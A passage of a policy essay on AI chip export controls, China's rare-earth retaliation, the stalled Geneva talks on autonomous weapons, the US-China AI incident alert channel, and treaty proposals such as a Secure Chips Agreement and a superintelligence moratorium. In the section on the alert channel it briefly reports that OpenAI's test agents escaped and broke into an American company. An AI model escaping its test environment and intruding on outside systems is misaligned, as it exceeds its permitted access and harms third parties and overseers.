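### How long a delay would matter?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. That is very little time in war planning, since navies take years to build ships and train crews. The lead could matter a great deal if AI were about to improve itself rapidly, because the leader might then pull away for good. But China would also have the most to fear from being behind in that case, so it seems less likely to accept the delay calmly.

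A shorter delay can still help if governments use it, for example to protect aircraft or repair vulnerable networks. The case for denial as a peace policy is therefore fairly good when denial keeps a specific tool from a specific military user long enough to prepare a defence. It is much weaker when the aim is to keep a whole country behind, because the army can get priority access to whatever the country has, and the country has reason to resent the policy.

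### China's own export controls

China has responded to American export controls largely by imposing its own. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, Beijing banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition. China also refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earth metals, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them. The resulting shortage threatened to stop factories in the United States and Europe. The licensing rule was more likely a response to the sweeping tariffs President Trump had announced two days earlier, although *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) presents it as retaliation for the chip controls.

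The link to export controls was clearer in October 2025. Ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to companies owned by listed organisations, China added five more rare earths to its own export controls. It also claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as BIS claims authority over chips made abroad with American tools.

China paused the October measures a month later and has extended the pause until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban runs until 27 January, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. The licence requirements of April 2025 remain in force. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which go into the magnets of electric cars, wind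 turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

A Chinese official could defend those licences with the same four premises, arguing that fewer magnets mean fewer American missiles and that a weaker American force in the Pacific makes war less likely. Few people in Washington would accept this argument. They would be more likely to suspect China of preparing to take Taiwan. That is a good reason to expect Chinese officials to be just as suspicious of the American argument.

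On 24 April 2026 China used the same kind of control against European arms suppliers. Wikborg Rein's *Export controls alert* (2026) lists seven organisations: Hensoldt of Germany, FN Herstal and FN Browning of Belgium, and Excalibur Army, Omnipol, VZLU Aerospace and SpaceKnow of the Czech Republic. Chinese exporters may not sell them dual-use items, and foreigners may not supply them with dual-use items of Chinese origin. A French company that supplied Hensoldt with a part containing Chinese material could therefore break Chinese law.

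The commerce ministry said that the seven had taken part in arms sales to Taiwan or colluded with its authorities, and described the ban as consistent with China's non-proliferation obligations. The ban was not a reply to the chip controls. It is the closest of all these measures to a traditional arms embargo, since it targets named suppliers of a possible opponent. It could also weaken Ukraine's defences if Hensoldt, which makes air-defence radars that Ukraine uses, could not replace its Chinese materials.

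### Countries in the second tier

Countries outside the rivalry have objected to how American rules rank them. The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the tier with limits on chip purchases, although the EU is a single market. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. When BIS abandoned the framework, it said that downgrading dozens of countries would have damaged relations with them.

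The November 2026 rule brought back a narrower ranking of countries by singling out Malaysia, Singapore and three others. Smuggling gives it a better justification than the framework had. But under the exemption for American companies that Morrison Foerster describes, an American cloud company in Johor can get chips without the licence a Malaysian competitor next door needs. BIS may well find American companies easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

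The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives countries unequal status, and many of them resent it. But the states without nuclear weapons signed it in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The countries on the US Bureau of Industry and Security's list did not agree to the export controls and received no such promise.

### Trading controls away

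In the trade truce of late 2025, the United States lowered tariffs, and China agreed to act against fentanyl ingredients, buy soybeans and pause its rare-earth controls. Both countries also suspended some export controls, including the Affiliates Rule on the American side. In its Federal Register notice (2025), BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save exporters 245 licence applications, but it gave no security reason for the change. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, when the truce and the suspension of China's October measures also end.

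Chips have also been part of trade bargaining. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that renewed H20 sales were part of the deal over rare-earth magnets. The later tariff on the H200 raises money but does not make the chip less useful to an army. Chatham House criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or a concession to trade.

Arms control consists of bargains, and the superpowers often gave up one weapon to limit another, so bargaining over an export control does not by itself discredit it. The bargain should be judged by what the United States gets in return. Relaxing a control could have served the control's purpose if China had agreed to keep rented chips from its armed forces, but not if China offered only soybeans. Magnets are an intermediate case because American missile makers need them, though in that exchange the United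 States got relief from Chinese pressure rather than a limit on Chinese arms.

The United States has not bargained away every control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the data centre rule on 16 November 2026, just as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping (The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, 2026). The meeting left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting the rule. The Treasury Secretary had also announced the extension of the truce in September, so an outsider can hardly tell whether the rule was a security measure, a negotiating move or both.

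When Washington relaxes an export control in exchange for farm purchases, Beijing can conclude that the United States is probably not preparing an attack, which favours peace. But Beijing also learns that retaliation works, since its rare-earth controls helped win the suspension of an American rule. Such deals may also weaken allies' support for controls. Washington asked the Dutch government to give up sales of ASML's machines for common security, and the Dutch have less reason to keep doing so if Washington may exchange its own restrictions for a better trade deal.

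## Could rival states agree on common limits to the spread of AI?

The trade truce between the United States and China suspends some export controls, but either government can restore its own when the truce ends. A common limit would have to bind both countries, and probably other suppliers too. States could negotiate one through the Wassenaar Arrangement, at the United Nations, or in the direct talks on AI that the United States and China began in 2026. The two countries have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither has accepted a restriction on its own AI industry.

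### Control lists without Russia's consent

Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it can block any addition to the lists. SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed several proposed items, and that a growing number of states, as well as the EU, have responded by controlling those items themselves. Members still make small updates to the lists, and nobody has made a serious effort to dismantle the regime.

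Quantum computers are the clearest example. In 2023 and 2024 Spain, France, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands added nearly identical entries to their national export control lists. The entries cover machines with 34 or more qubits, the units a quantum computer calculates with, but those with 34 only if they make very few errors. The United States followed in September 2024 with controls on quantum computers, metal 3D printers, and equipment and know-how for the newest chips. It waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt similar ones. The EU's 2025 additions also included cooling systems for quantum computers, high-temperature coatings and electron microscopes for inspecting chips.

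A government can amend its national control list within months, whereas Wassenaar members normally approve changes once a year. Russia also had an interest in blocking these items, because many other members were trying to keep advanced technology from its army.

But national lists have less legitimacy. The Wassenaar lists officially target no one, so a non-member such as Singapore can copy them without taking sides. A list drawn up by the United States and its friends looks more like CoCom's. Exporters also have to track each country's entries, which may diverge over time.

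For chipmaking machines, the gain in speed probably outweighs these drawbacks, since nearly all the companies that make the best ones are in countries that have adopted the controls. The same approach would do much less to limit the spread of AI models. Even a Wassenaar entry that Russia accepted would not bind China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models.

### The complaint from importing countries

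Many governments object to supplier controls regardless of who draws up the lists. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly passed a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology, by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions. It urged states to drop restrictions on peaceful trade that conflict with their treaty obligations. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that a third resolution, adopted in 2024, again highlighted many states' criticism of both the supplier regimes and national controls.

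These resolutions are not binding, and China's own licences for rare earths weaken its position as their sponsor. The complaint is still reasonable, since importing countries had no say in the American rules. The complaint is also a practical problem for the suppliers, who need those countries' help to catch smugglers.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

States have made more progress in discussing the military use of AI than who may have it. Most talks on military use have concerned autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

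The parties held a review conference in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Supporters of a protocol replied that the drafters of that law did not have automated targeting in mind.

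Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the delegates weakened the text on the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

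An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

The convention's consensus rule would make agreement difficult even without determined opponents. If each of the 128 parties had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, and each decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28 per cent. The General Assembly can act by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for the resolution that began separate talks in New York.

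A majority could also write a treaty without the great powers, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but recent withdrawals show the weakness of that approach. SIPRI reports that Lithuania became the first state ever to leave a humanitarian arms control treaty when it withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty, citing Russia's war in Ukraine. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty. The landmine treaty still has force, with more than 150 members, but it lost the members most exposed to a rival outside it.

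### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also made promises about military AI that are not legally binding. The United States launched a political declaration in 2023 that more than 50 states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states promise to test military AI thoroughly, have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

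A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support since it began. Both the United States and China endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the next one, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

Such declarations may still influence how armies write their rules. They are of little use to exporters, who cannot tell from a promise to use AI responsibly which sales to refuse.

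### How a ban could help licensing officers

States have no common standard for military AI, so two conscientious officials could disagree about whether to approve the export of a model fine-tuned for a loitering munition's seeker. A ban on a particular use would provide a common standard.

One existing example of a common limit is a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently and forbids its parties to transfer them to anyone. Lasers, like software, are widely used, for example in surgery, printing and range-finding. The protocol does not restrict trade in lasers for these purposes, but a licensing officer in a member state must refuse an application to export a blinding laser.

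Suppose states similarly banned weapons that select and attack people without an operator's approval, which is close to what campaigners want. The officer would ask what the model had learned to recognise and whether an operator had to confirm each attack. A model that finds only armoured vehicles would go through the usual assessment. If the contractor had trained a version to find soldiers on foot and attack them without confirmation, both officials would have to refuse it.

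Governments could also add the banned weapon to the forbidden end uses in their catch-all controls. An exporter that knew a customer wanted an ordinary image-recognition program for such a weapon would then need a licence to export it, much as it already does for chemical weapons. The officer would no longer have to show that somebody had "specially designed" the program for the weapon.

A buyer might get around a ban of this kind after delivery, because the requirement for an operator's approval may be a single software setting that the buyer can change. The ban also would not limit the number of munitions. A state could still buy 5,000 that attack only vehicles and parked aircraft, and its neighbour would have the same reason as before to strike the launch sites first.

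### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have one earlier commitment to build on: in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to The Wire China, American media reported three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

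Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York on 20 September. The timing was poor because twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, probably with their government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless.

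Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system when they met at the White House later that month, although Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. In November Bessent said that both sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen that month and plan a fourth meeting in Miami.

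An alert channel fits Schelling and Halperin's idea of arms control well, because it could prevent a war that neither side wants. In July, OpenAI's test agents escaped and broke into an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and an early message through the channel could have explained what had happened.

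But a government conducting a real attack could send the same message. Beijing would want evidence, such as records of what the agents did, and those records would belong to a private company that might not want to share them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considers the lack of private-sector involvement a serious gap and doubts that the two governments would use the channel effectively. Past experience supports his doubt, since American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

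Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, because the two governments do not need to trust each other before they set up an alert system. They only have to recognise that both are vulnerable. This seems right for a first step, since either side would give up little by sending a warning and neither would have to open a laboratory to inspectors.

The talks between the US and China have not included limits on the spread of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the September meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend excluding both export controls and policy on open models. They want a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control-style bargaining. Leaving these subjects out makes the dialogue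 easier to sustain, but a common limit would depend on them.

Limits on open-weight models are the most obvious candidate for an agreement between the United States and China, since both have reason to fear terrorists and criminals who use them. The two governments could agree, for example, that developers must give software companies a few months to fix vulnerabilities before publishing a model that is much better at hacking. But most of the companies affected would be Chinese, because the leading American companies mostly keep their weights closed. Beijing would probably want something in return, most naturally looser chip controls.

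### Two proposals for a binding regime

Some researchers have designed much more ambitious agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

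| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | No nuclear weapons for any member except five | No large purchases of the best AI chips by states without approved safeguards; no excessively risky training | No training above 10²⁴ operations; restrictions on some AI research; no more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside monitored sites |
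| Inspectors | International Atomic Energy Agency | A new International AI Agency, with audits of chip suppliers and data centres | A joint technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence agencies |
| Benefits for members | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament | Access to the best chips | Assurance that no rival is building superintelligence; access to computing for permitted uses |
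| Treatment of non-members | Nuclear supplies only under inspection | No large purchases until they comply | Chip controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects |

Belfield proposes building on existing export controls in stages. Suppliers would first assign every advanced chip an identifier and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from just six American and Taiwanese companies. Random audits would follow, and then chips with built-in security features. Members would wait until the last stage to refuse chips to countries that had not accepted the agency's safeguards.

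The proposal would give importing countries a published standard that they could meet in return for chips, which the present American rules do not. Belfield argues that even China would be better off, because it would have a way to get restrictions lifted. He acknowledges that the proposal still divides the world into states that make the rules and states that follow them. Countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent that.

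Access to chips also looks like a weaker inducement than it did in 2024. Belfield assumed that states would join to keep that access, but in 2026 China turned away most of the H200s it could have bought. China might value Nvidia's newest chips more, but a government that wants its own chip industry will not concede much for a supply that its rival can cut off. The offer would appeal more to countries with no prospect of making advanced chips themselves.

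Scher and colleagues would instead start with the two rivals, the United States and China, which would lead the coalition through an Executive Council and accept the same severe limits on training. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both from 2025, took about four and five times as many training operations, respectively, as the draft would allow. Developers would need approval and monitoring for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

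The limit of 16 chips is based on how long training would take. At 40 per cent of their advertised speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, but five years to reach 10²⁴. A group that kept its chips out of sight could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but would struggle to carry out a banned training run.

Better algorithms would gradually undermine this limit. If they halved the operations needed every nine months, as they once did in image recognition, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 16 times as many today. This is why the draft also restricts research. Inspectors would have to enforce those restrictions mainly through interviews and whistleblowers, and a few people working on a new idea are much harder to find than a data centre.

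Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. A government that considers extinction unlikely has little reason to do the same. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. The Geneva conference is consistent with that view, since Russia and the United States would not even commit to negotiating about one kind of weapon.

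### Are AI chips like uranium?

Both proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, where inspectors concentrate on the material that is hardest to produce. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, and chips to the uranium. Each dual-use item that the nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many stages of AI chip production have only one to three. By that measure, chips should be easier to control than those items.

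The strongest objection to the comparison with nuclear controls is that uranium and plutonium have few civilian uses. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and their governments know where those stations are, whereas companies sell AI chips by the million to customers in almost every industry. Belfield replies that the chips in question are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could leave phones, cars and ordinary computers alone.

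Proponents also reply that chips, unlike software, can be counted. In one respect they are easier to account for than plutonium, which inspectors have to measure. At full capacity, Japan's Rokkasho plant should separate about eight tonnes of plutonium from used fuel each year. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb. With chips, inspectors can use serial numbers to check whether each one is there.

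There are so many chips that even a small error rate in a registry would matter. If a registry lost track of 1 per cent of OpenAI's reported computing power, the equivalent of 18,000 Nvidia B300s would be missing. That is almost nine times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and each B300 is far more powerful than the chips DeepSeek used. Suppliers also sold millions of chips before any registry existed, and Scher and colleagues would use shipping records, electricity data, surprise inspections and intelligence to find them. Belfield's first six companies do not include Huawei, so the registry would miss a growing share of China's chips unless China took part.

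The nuclear comparison fits models worst, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory would reveal the loss as it would with stolen plutonium. A copy is useless without chips to run it, as proponents point out, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Sixteen H200s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights. The draft agreement would allow anyone to keep those chips outside a monitored site, because they do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. A small group could therefore obey the chip limit and still run one of the largest models ever published. To prevent that, states would have to agree on limits before the developer released the weights.
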